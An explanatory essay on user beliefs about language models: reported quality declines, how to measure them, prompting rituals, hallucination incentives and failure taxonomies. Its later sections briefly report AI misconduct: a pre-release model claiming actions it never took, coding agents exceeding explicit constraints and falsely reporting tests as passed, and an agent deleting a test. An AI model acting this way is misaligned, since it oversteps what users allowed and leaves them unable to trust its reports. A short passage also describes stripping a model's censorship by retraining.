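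Users are partly right about intent. Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in exchange for speed, but the forgetting was an accident, and the company didn't expect the length limits to do any harm. It says, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is consistent with lowering the default only if "model" means the weights and not the product. The distinction matters to engineers, but Claude Code customers get both together. One commenter learned of the new default only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day to it.

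It is unclear whether a shortage of computing power was behind the trade-off. Anthropic denied to Axios that it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the company as saying that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure at peak hours, though it insisted that the faults had specific technical causes. Medium effort always uses less computing power, so the saving doesn't show why the company chose it. Users were also suspicious because the explanation had changed. Nolan reports that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame, and that some said they felt "gaslit".

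It is just as hard to say how much worse Claude became. Nolan cites the security firm TrustedSec, whose chief executive reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and the testing company Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of the tasks it gave to the new Opus 4.7. Two older models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, had scored 51% and 50%, so the Veracode figure is no evidence of a collapse. The two firms measured different things, and neither figure isolates the effect of the three changes.

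### Other complaints, other causes

Companies have changed models without changing their names since the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the model behind ChatGPT and, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* notes, found that the two behaved differently on several tasks. This showed that a user could be right to suspect a change, but not that the model had declined in general, since a model can get worse at one task and better at another, or fail an automated test because it now formats its answers differently.

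Another wave of complaints came in August and September 2025. Anthropic traced it to three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. The company had not weakened the model, but affected users did get worse answers.

In September 2026, users began complaining about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within days of its release. On 12 September the product lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said the team had worked with users to find and fix several defects, according to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Three days later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that an update had eased the problem without ending it, and repeated claims that the system had sent many Chinese-speaking users to weaker models. The article was uploaded by a user and gives little evidence for these claims, but the defects were real,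 since OpenAI acknowledged them.

The article describes a test that users were sharing. They give Astra three random challenges and paste the answers into a web page, which tries to identify the model from them. The idea is that a language model asked for random numbers tends to produce recognisable patterns. If it works, the test could reveal that a company has substituted another model, which users can't tell from the quality of its answers. But it wouldn't detect a fault like the Claude Code bug, where the right model was working with missing information.

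Two months later, *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) raised a suspicion about cost-saving. It compared GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with the models they faced on a leaderboard for coding agents. Both produced much less reasoning than their opponents, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had not stood out. The difference was measured, but cost-saving is an interpretation of it. A model may also reason less because it needs fewer steps, so the quality of the work has to be measured separately. These versions also had new names, so users at least knew that something had changed.

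### When the judge changes

People can also become harder to please. During the Claude Code argument, a commenter called beering said that users had been complaining of decline since GPT-4 but had never produced any evidence, despite having all their old conversations. Beering blamed "new model shininess turning into raised expectations". Another user replied that Claude had just done much worse on nearly the same task than two weeks earlier. Comparing results on similar tasks over time is the right kind of evidence, though one comparison is hardly proof.

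*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested the idea on a much larger scale with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They choose the better answer, call it a tie or vote that both are bad, and only then learn the models' names. The paper used only votes in which both models were frozen, meaning dated versions that a company had promised not to change or models whose weights were public and fixed. It excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that could point to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models.

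For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is steep given that the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

To explain how this could happen without any change in the models, the researchers describe each voter as having a threshold, *r*. If the voter sees the quality of the two answers as *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, then:

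both are bad if max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

Suppose one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 7. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second answer. A year later, the voter's threshold has risen to 8, so they reject both, even though the second answer is still better. Rising standards should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model people prefer.

The 2024 votes, which make up 92% of the total, fit this well. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The 2023 votes fit less well because the stronger model's share fell during the first few months, but there were few votes and few models then.

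Individual voters became harsher over time, so the average did not rise only because fussier people joined the site. Among 24,508 voters who had used it for at least a month, the same voters' rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points, although this rests on only 11,642 votes. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote, probably because they had got used to better AI elsewhere.

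Meanwhile, the models on the site were improving quickly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all votes, including those on new models, the share of "both are bad" was 19.4% at the beginning and 20.6% at the end, so users' expectations had risen roughly as fast as the models had improved.

Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, so a single impressive answer did not seem to raise people's standards, even briefly. This is consistent with standards that rise slowly.

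None of the other causes the researchers checked accounted for the increase. It remained when they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. It also remained for models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which makes a hidden change in how companies ran the models less likely. Between updates to the website, the increase was still 1.03 to 2.61 points, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

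Still, the researchers didn't have the text of the prompts or answers, so they couldn't check whether people's requests had become harder in ways the labels missed. They identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold, which would raise *r*, from noticing more mistakes, which would lower *q*, and the researchers count both as becoming pickier. Because the models on the site improved almost in a straight line over time, the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The votes end in August 2024 and come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots, so the rate may be quite different for someone who uses a coding agent all day in 2026.

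The study shows that people will complain about a model that hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that any particular complaint is mistaken. Standards on Arena rose gradually, so rising standards are a poor explanation for a sharp decline that many people report in the same week. However, a sudden rise in complaints may not mean that the model got worse. Rejections on Arena jumped in August 2024, when traffic to the site surged, and a forum that suddenly attracts new members could see a similar jump in complaints.

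Companies can correct for the drift by continuing to collect votes on a few frozen models. If people become equally harsh towards all of them, the people have probably changed. When the researchers adjusted the results for each of 18 frozen models using votes on other models, the average monthly increase fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### How small a decline can one person notice?

Even a user with stable standards would struggle to detect a modest decline. Suppose a coding agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, and someone tries 50 tasks with the old version and 50 different ones with the new version. Chance alone moves the difference between the two scores by about nine points in either direction, three times the real decline. About 40% of the time, the weaker version would do at least as well as the stronger one.

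A standard calculation shows how many tasks a reliable comparison would take:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual results vary, and 0.03 is the decline. The result is the number of tasks needed for each version, so the user would need more than 7,500 in total. At 20 tasks a day, that would take over a year, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

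Large declines are far easier to detect. A user can spot a fall in success rate from 70% to 50% with about 90 tasks on each version, which a heavy user might get through in a week or two. A user's impression that a model has got much worse therefore deserves more trust than an impression that it has got slightly worse. Reading thousands of other people's posts isn't a reliable way to detect small declines either, because satisfied users rarely post.

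### Comparing the same tasks

Much of the uncertainty in that calculation comes from giving the two versions different tasks, because one set may be easier. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. It adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

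The test ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail, because these don't show which version is better. It uses only the "flips", the tasks on which just one version succeeds. If the versions are equally good, a flip is equally likely to go either way. If the old version succeeds on more of them than chance would plausibly explain, the new one is probably worse.

Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the old one passes 700 while the new one passes 670. In an unpaired test, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it would not usually count as evidence of a decline. Now suppose the new version failed 65 tasks that the old one had passed, and passed 35 that the old one had failed. The chance of getting 65 or more heads in 100 coin tosses is about 0.2%, so the task-by-task results are strong evidence of a decline,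 even though the total scores are the same as before.

If about one task in ten flips, which is typical of the comparisons that Kübler and colleagues discuss, detecting a fall from 70% to 67% takes about 870 tasks instead of 3,760. It takes about 690 if the test checks only for declines, as theirs does. The reduction is smaller when flips are more common, because they add random variation. Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out tasks that a model always passes or always fails. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half the questions while keeping most of the ones that flipped.

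Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the model hasn't changed. When the researchers reran the same model with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can produce slightly different results and eventually a different word. When a user finds that an old prompt no longer works, this variation may be the only cause.

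The method can also test the more technical version of the "nerfed" theory, that companies save money by storing a model's numbers less precisely. The effect of this compression depended heavily on how it was done. An 8-bit version of a small Llama model, for example, showed no detectable loss on about 25,000 questions, while a 4-bit version lost 1.73 points. The 4-bit version of a larger Llama model fell from 57% to 18%, but a bug in the software running it probably caused most of that drop, since the drop was much smaller in other software. A company could therefore compress a model without noticeably harming it, and a software bug could make a model's answers much worse even if the company wasn't trying to save money.

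The smallest drop that the researchers report as significant was 0.3 points, on about 20,000 questions. That result was borderline. They flag a model if any of three ways of combining the results gives a p-value below 5%, and only two of the three did. Because any one of the three is enough, false alarms can occur more than 5% of the time.

A heavy user could use the same method by saving a few hundred tasks with clear right answers and running them regularly through the product they actually use. They would have to start before they suspected a problem, because the company may withdraw the old version, and they could not then collect results from it for comparison. They still couldn't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible, and they would detect only faults that the tasks provoke. Anthropic could have run thousands of coding tasks in March 2026 and still missed the forgetting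 bug if no session had been left idle for an hour.

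## Where do users' explanations contradict research findings?

Some folk theories are easier to test than the claim that a model has got worse. To test the belief that threats improve a model's answers, researchers can ask one model the same questions with and without a threat and count the correct answers. A belief about how a product works, such as that it looks up its answers, is even easier to check for anyone who knows which tools the product has.

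### Looking up the answer

In a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Many programmers also think that such tools use a database. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) cites several studies that found this belief, including one in which it was the most common among students. In another, programmers described ChatGPT as searching Google when the logs showed that web search was off.

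A model without a search tool computes its answer from its weights, which hold a compressed and incomplete version of the patterns in its training text, rather than looking the answer up in a database. It can therefore write a sentence nobody has written before, or cite an article that doesn't exist. Someone who pictures a database will expect a missing fact to produce no result, and the same question to produce the same answer every time.

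O'Brien's team also looked for misconceptions in 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the chatbot in them could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. The team counted any request that needed one of these abilities as a possible misconception. At least two raters agreed that 50 of the conversations contained one. In 20 of those, the user seemed to expect web access, and in 14 the user asked for checks that would require running the program. Only four referred to an earlier conversation.

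These counts are rough. Three colleagues who labelled a sample afterwards agreed only modestly with the original labels (0.43 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders). Someone who writes "remove all errors from this program" may believe the chatbot can run the program, or may only want its best attempt. The logs are also little help in studying the database belief, because people who hold it type much the same questions as people who don't.

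A chatbot can encourage these mistakes. One user asked for a value that appears to be *e* to the power of 0.75. The chatbot wrote a short program to calculate it, then printed "Output: 2.117" without running the program. The number was correct, so the user had no reason to be suspicious. One of the researchers also knew of a chatbot that told someone a task would take several weeks, and the person came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

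Many current products search the web, run code and save notes about their users, so some of these requests would be sensible today. Whether a belief is correct can depend on the product and on whether the user pays for it. This also applies to the belief that a chatbot remembers every conversation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends asking where a product stores information, since the company may keep logs and profiles long after a conversation ends.

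### Tips, threats and good manners

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" with physical violence, according to Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) started from the opposite impression. Its researchers had noticed in their own extensive use that rude prompts got less useful answers, which could make a frustrated user even ruder.

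Early tests of how politeness affects performance also disagreed. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) found that rude prompts could lower performance and that moderate politeness usually worked best, although the ideal amount depended on the language and the model. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that models did better on multiple-choice questions when the prompts were rude.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, helps explain how both results could arise. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers then counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90 times or at least 51 times. They compared these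 two wordings for both models at all three thresholds, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear difference. GPT-4o mini got about six percentage points more of the questions right at least 51 times when the prompt said "please".

The change of wording had large effects on individual questions that the averages did not show. For GPT-4o, it moved the success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps that large over 100 attempts. Politeness can therefore make a difference on a particular question, but nobody knows in advance whether it will help or hurt. A small test could easily contain more questions that favour one tone than the other.

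Ordinary variation between runs can also look like an effect of tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times for each prompt tone. It averaged 88.7% with polite prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.6% with sycophantic ones. The ten runs with very polite prompts ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, so someone who tried each tone once could have seen a difference several times larger than the gap between the averages.

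Promising a model money makes little difference to its accuracy either. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. Each model tried each task 20 times. The models were right 68.6% of the time when the prompt promised $0.50 for every correct answer, and 68.1% when it said there would be no payment. Some models gained or lost up to ten points on some tasks, but in no consistent direction. The paper's tables include p-values above 1, which are impossible, so the percentages are better evidence than the p-values.

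Emotional appeals have slightly more effect, though not reliably. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing happiness, fear, anger and other emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were small and no emotion was consistently best, although the effects varied more on questions about social situations. On school-level maths problems, adding an emotional sentence never changed a model's score by more than 1.8 points, while paraphrasing the problem lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Users who rewrite a failed prompt and add a plea may therefore credit the plea for a change that came from the rewriting.

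Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, found that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic, which is a drawback for someone who wants honest criticism.

The reverse of this belief has better support, because discouraging a model does seem to make its work worse. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added various sentences to tasks for five models. Promises of $1,000 and threats of punishment made the models report more motivation, but did not reliably improve their work. Telling them that a task was meaningless or futile made their answers shorter and worse. However, one of these prompts said there was "no point in trying hard", so the models may have been following an instruction.

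### Acting as an expert

In June 2023 a popular guide on Reddit advised people to tell ChatGPT to act in a particular role. Researchers have since tested the advice many times. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) evaluated four model families on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona did not improve their answers overall.

More recent results differ on whether expert personas are harmless. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona improved performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one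 and 66.3% with a long one. Both teams used open models much weaker than today's best, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models.

Hu and colleagues also found that expert personas improved writing, role-play and the extraction of information from text, where format and tone matter, but made coding worse. In one example, a model asked for a professional email wrote a fuller and better organised one with a writing persona. In another, a model correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least three with two dice, then got it wrong when told to be a maths expert. A user who mainly reads the results may well conclude that the expert persona is better, because they can easily see the improvement but not the errors.

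Even when a persona helps, users may be wrong about why. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained to reason step by step, and almost any persona improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science. An expert in the right subject did little or no better than a randomly chosen persona, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra text rather than the expertise. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, adding irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered performance by almost 30 points in the worst case.

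### The winter break

When users complained in late 2023 that ChatGPT had become lazy, some proposed that it was taking a winter break. They suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and that it was doing the same because its hidden instructions included the date.

The effect of the date on a model's answers was easy to test, because a programmer can put any date in the instructions. One developer reported that GPT-4 Turbo gave shorter answers when told it was December than when told it was May. Others repeated the test and found no reliable difference.

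If the calendar had caused the laziness, it should have disappeared in January, but OpenAI was still announcing a fix in February. The test also measured only length, and a shorter answer isn't necessarily a lazier one. The theory was not absurd, though, because models imitate patterns in their training text and many products tell them the date.

### Asking the model what went wrong

After a failure, such as a coding agent deleting a test, many people ask the model why it happened, and the answer usually sounds reasonable.

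O'Brien and colleagues call the belief behind this "native explainability". One of them had watched a developer ask a model why it had suggested some code. The developer was confident that the answer would describe the model's actual reasoning. But a model answers that question as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It can process its earlier output, sometimes including reasoning it wrote before acting, but it has no record of the calculations that led to each word. The reason it gives for deleting a test may therefore be plausible but unrelated to why it deleted the test.

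The answer can also be false about what the model did. O'Brien and colleagues quote an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, then elaborately justified those claims when users challenged it. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a model's own account to work out what went wrong, as Beyer did when building a taxonomy with Claude's help.

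Still, models' reports about themselves aren't always arbitrary. Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100, and the ratings were similar when the researchers asked again. When the models chose between two tasks in a separate session, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. When their choice was consistent, they had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings also correlated modestly with better work (0.33), though another language model judged the quality.

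However, task category accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings. The models gave low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, and high ratings to explaining code. They could have learned from human writing that people find counting tedious, without any access to their own workings. A self-report can therefore help predict what a model will do without revealing why.

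An agent's explanation of its own failure is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the agent blames an ambiguous instruction, the user can clarify it and run the task several times in new chats. If the agent claims to have run the tests, the user can check the log.

### Where false answers come from

When a model invents a fact, users often treat it as a bug the company has failed to fix, or blame their own prompt. Either explanation can be right in a particular case, since a fault in the software around the model can keep the right document from reaching it, and a vague question makes a wrong answer more likely. But neither explains why models so often give a confident answer when they could express uncertainty.

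OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that the way models are trained and scored rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance even when *p* is tiny. If developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on such tests, they will tend to favour the ones that guess.

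The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs *c* points:

average score from guessing = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. If such a fact hardly appeared in a model's training data, the model can only guess or decline to answer. Changing the scoring would affect whether it guesses or declines, but would not supply the missing fact.

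The prompt can also affect whether a model expresses doubt or answers confidently, so users who blame their prompts are partly right. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the small open model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems under two instructions, one promising credit for expressing doubt when uncertain and the other for confident, concise answers. The model expressed doubt more often under the first instruction and made four confident errors, versus eight under the second. This is weak evidence, with only 24 runs in each condition, but the direction fits the argument about incentives.

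Giving a model the right documents usually improves its accuracy. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites a test of current knowledge in which adding search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. But a colleague of someone on O'Brien's team wrongly believed that uploading a data file would prevent any hallucination about the data. The model can still miss the relevant part of the file or misreport it.

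### Experts' folk theories

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that many slogans used by researchers, journalists and policymakers make a reasonable point about one feature of a language model but mislead when people treat them as descriptions of the whole system.

Lin traces the errors to four distinctions that people overlook. The first is between a model's training goal and what the finished product can do. The second is between the full range of answers a model could give and the one it gives. The third is between information in the weights, in the current context and in outside storage. The fourth is between competence at a task and agency, which involves having goals and intentions of one's own.

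| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Models start by learning to predict the next piece of text | Training goal and finished product |
| "It's the average of the internet" | Training captures common patterns in a huge amount of text | Range of possible answers and a particular answer |
| "It just memorises its training data" | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Kinds of memory |
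| "It remembers everything about me", or "it remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, but products can store information separately | Kinds of memory |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Training and the software added later |
| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models are good at many tasks without having a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

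The matrix works well on the first two rows. AlphaEvolve, a search system built around language models, improved on the best known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems. An average of existing text couldn't have contained those improvements. They didn't come from the language model alone, because the system also had a program that scored each attempt, which supports Lin's advice to judge the whole system.

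Lin's evidence that experts hold these theories is more mixed. It includes academic publishers' policies, two of which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", a sweeping claim that doesn't specify any task. But Lin also criticises the Association for Psychological Science for warning that models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Models can produce such text, and an editor could warn of this without believing that models are just autocomplete.

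The contradiction in the fifth row is only partial. Lin argues that safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a filter over a neutral core. But Lin also describes how independent groups removed much of the political censorship from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by retraining it or editing its weights, while largely preserving its test scores. Users who think a company's restrictions sit on top of an intact model are wrong about where those restrictions are, but in this case they were nearly right about the effect of removing them. The case offers less support to people who call a model "lobotomized", because if the censorship had done broad damage, removing it should have raised the scores noticeably.

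The last row is the most disputed. Lin treats it as settled that models lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness, and recommends using words such as "belief" only for carefully specified functions. Nahum and colleagues define motivation by its effects on behaviour, as Lin advises, and conclude that models act as if they have it. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each request starts a fixed computational process and the model always runs at its maximum.

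That explanation goes well beyond Belotti's results and looks like a folk theory itself. Belotti's team set the reasoning effort of adjustable models to "high" and capped the length of their output, which limited how much the models could vary. In other experiments, wording changed how much models wrote. Threatening a loss of money made models in Nahum's study give longer answers, and GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt rewarded caution. Whether this counts as effort depends on how effort is defined. Lin's matrix can stop people from inferring that a model cared more because it wrote more, but it can't establish that models have no goals, and none of these experiments tests whether they are conscious.

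### Why false theories survive

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, whatever the user's tone. It fails once, so the user adds a threat and tries again. The second attempt has a 60% chance of success, so most people who try a threat will then see the model succeed. Sending the original prompt again would have worked just as often, but few people do that, because repeating a request that has just failed seems pointless.

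If 1,000 people each try the threat after three such failures, about 216 will see it work every time. They have the best stories to post, and people who saw it fail have little reason to write about it. The same can happen with personas, apologies and any other ritual that people mostly try after a failure.

Someone who does run the comparison can still be misled by testing only one favourite prompt. Meincke and colleagues found that "please" made a large difference on some questions, so a user could correctly find that it works on one question and wrongly conclude that it works in general. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* reports a similar problem. Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but predicting the best one in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a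 program that chose an emotion for each question, but it was trained on thousands of scored answers, which no user has.

Companies can also benefit from the belief that a better prompt would have worked. Windows Central reports that the most common complaint to Microsoft's AI division was that Copilot wasn't as good as ChatGPT. Microsoft blamed users' prompting skills, and later launched a training programme called Copilot Academy.

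Most rituals take so little effort that they aren't worth disproving. A threat takes a few seconds to type, whereas confirming a difference as small as the half-point in Belotti's experiment would take roughly 136,000 tasks with each wording, by the same calculation as for a decline in a model. A persona that lowers accuracy does more harm, but the user never sees the answer the model would have given without it. To test a persona, users could take a few dozen problems with known answers, toss a coin to decide which ones get the persona, and start a new chat for each. That would be enough to reveal a large effect, and most users don't need to know about smaller ones.

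## Which failures do users miss, and which do research taxonomies miss?

Users build theories about the failures they notice. If telling a model to act as an expert makes it less accurate and the user doesn't notice, the user has no reason to look for an explanation. Researchers build taxonomies from the failures in their data, so a fault they have never recorded won't get a category, even if many people run into it. Four large studies drew on different records and reached different conclusions about which failures are most common.

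### What people complain about on Reddit

*Towards Trustworthy AI* covers seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Its researchers collected top-ranked discussions held on 51 Reddit forums between November 2022 and June 2025, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model then picked out the complaints and assigned each to one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its choices matched the researchers' own 87% of the time on a sample of 200.

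Problems with validity and reliability, such as invented facts and inconsistent answers, made up an average of 61.3% of complaints across the seven chatbots, and 58.39% of all complaints pooled together. Fairness accounted for only 4.52%, privacy for 3.85% and explainability for 1.23%.

Users rarely mention explainability, perhaps because they don't mind its absence. They can easily see when a chatbot hasn't explained itself, but one user wrote, "Probably an average user wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic." On privacy, the researchers suggest that people may see sharing their data as an unavoidable condition of using the product. One Gemini user complained that refusing to let Google train on their conversations meant losing their whole chat history.

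The fairness figure probably overstates how often people complained about bias, because it includes complaints from students who resented classmates for using chatbots to get the same grade with no effort. One complaint that did concern bias came from a user with cancer, who was hurt when ChatGPT hinted that a better diet and more exercise might have prevented it. That user could see the problem in the response, but someone who gets worse advice than another person would have got can't tell from the response alone.

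A failure may account for a low share of complaints because it is rare, hard to see or unimportant to the people who post. Using top-ranked discussions also favours widespread problems, since a problem that thousands of readers recognise is more likely to attract votes than one that affects a few people badly.

### Bug reports and research papers

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares the failures that researchers describe with those that developers report. It sorts 397 records from papers about AI agents and 1,196 from bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 GitHub projects into 65 types. The table gives some of the largest differences.

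| Type of failure | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input has the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterprets what it observes | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent's actions don't match its plan | 4.3% | 1.0% |

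An outage usually produces an error message, which a developer can paste into a bug report. A bad plan may lead only to a disappointing result an hour later, and the developer may complain about the result without tracing it to the plan. Researchers have more incentive to study planning, because they can build a benchmark for it but would struggle to publish a paper about a single outage. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Li and colleagues say only that the two sources make different failures visible, and that their figures don't show how often either kind happens.

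Their search also favoured failures with obvious symptoms, because the search terms included "crash" and "timeout". One bug report could supply several records, and the GitHub data end in 2025. Still, the broad contrast is robust. On GitHub, 77.3% of the failures arose while the agent was carrying out a task, compared with 30.7% in the papers. This gap barely changed when the researchers left out the ten largest projects, or when they used only the 22 empirical studies of language-model agents.

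Most of these failures wouldn't fit MAST, the taxonomy of failures in agent teams. When the researchers matched their 65 types with its 14 modes, 67% of the records from papers and 63% of those from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart. They also examined 50 randomly chosen episodes individually and judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, compared with 33 based on the matched types. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. MAST has little to offer a developer whose agent is calling a service that no longer exists, though it covers coordination between agents in more detail than the new taxonomy does.

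The new taxonomy also has gaps. Li and colleagues stopped revising it and then applied it to 69 failures from 12 later papers. All but one fit its existing types. The exception, a "context collapse", may need its own type.

The same research shows how easily a user could blame the wrong thing. If an agent's request to an outside service fails, the agent may have filled in the request incorrectly, the service may be down, or the service may have sent back a garbled reply that the agent should have checked. In the largest cluster of GitHub failures, where agents were using tools or running code, 61% of the 771 episodes originated outside the agent, so a user who concluded each time that the model had got worse would usually have been wrong.

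*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers users who had access to more of the system. They had downloaded a DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen model and were running or training it on hardware they managed themselves. The researchers confirmed 705 failures among 5,302 GitHub reports from before late April 2025. Two people labelled each failure, with agreement (kappa) above 0.92.

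Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures. About 71% of all failures came from the user's settings or from the software and hardware around the model, most often from an incompatible library. Of the 239 reports of incorrect behaviour, mostly gibberish, endless repetition or similar problems, 58% came from the settings or the surrounding software and hardware. Another 17% came from bugs in the code that prepares text for the model, mainly in the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model works with.

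These figures apply to people who run their own models. People who chat in a browser don't install libraries, so they don't file this kind of report. The company's engineers handle such faults, and users may notice only a few weeks of worse answers, as some Claude users did in August and September 2025. The researchers also began with a keyword search for words such as "error" and "crash", which would probably miss a user who wrote that the answers seemed a little shallow.

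Fixing conspicuous failures can make the others look more common. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, crashes fell from 81.3% of reported failures to 61.8%, while the share for incorrect behaviour more than doubled, from 14.0% to 29.4%. But total reports fell by 68%, so reports of incorrect behaviour actually fell by about a third.

### What developers object to

Forum posts and bug reports leave out most of the small failures that people correct and forget. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these in the logs of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. It counted a failure only if the developer objected or made a correction. A language model found 29,896 possible episodes, then rejected almost half of them in a second check. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of that sample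 genuine.

The most common complaint, in 38.33% of the episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column accept empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, such as by saying that an upload or a test had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. These percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, and an episode could have more than one label.

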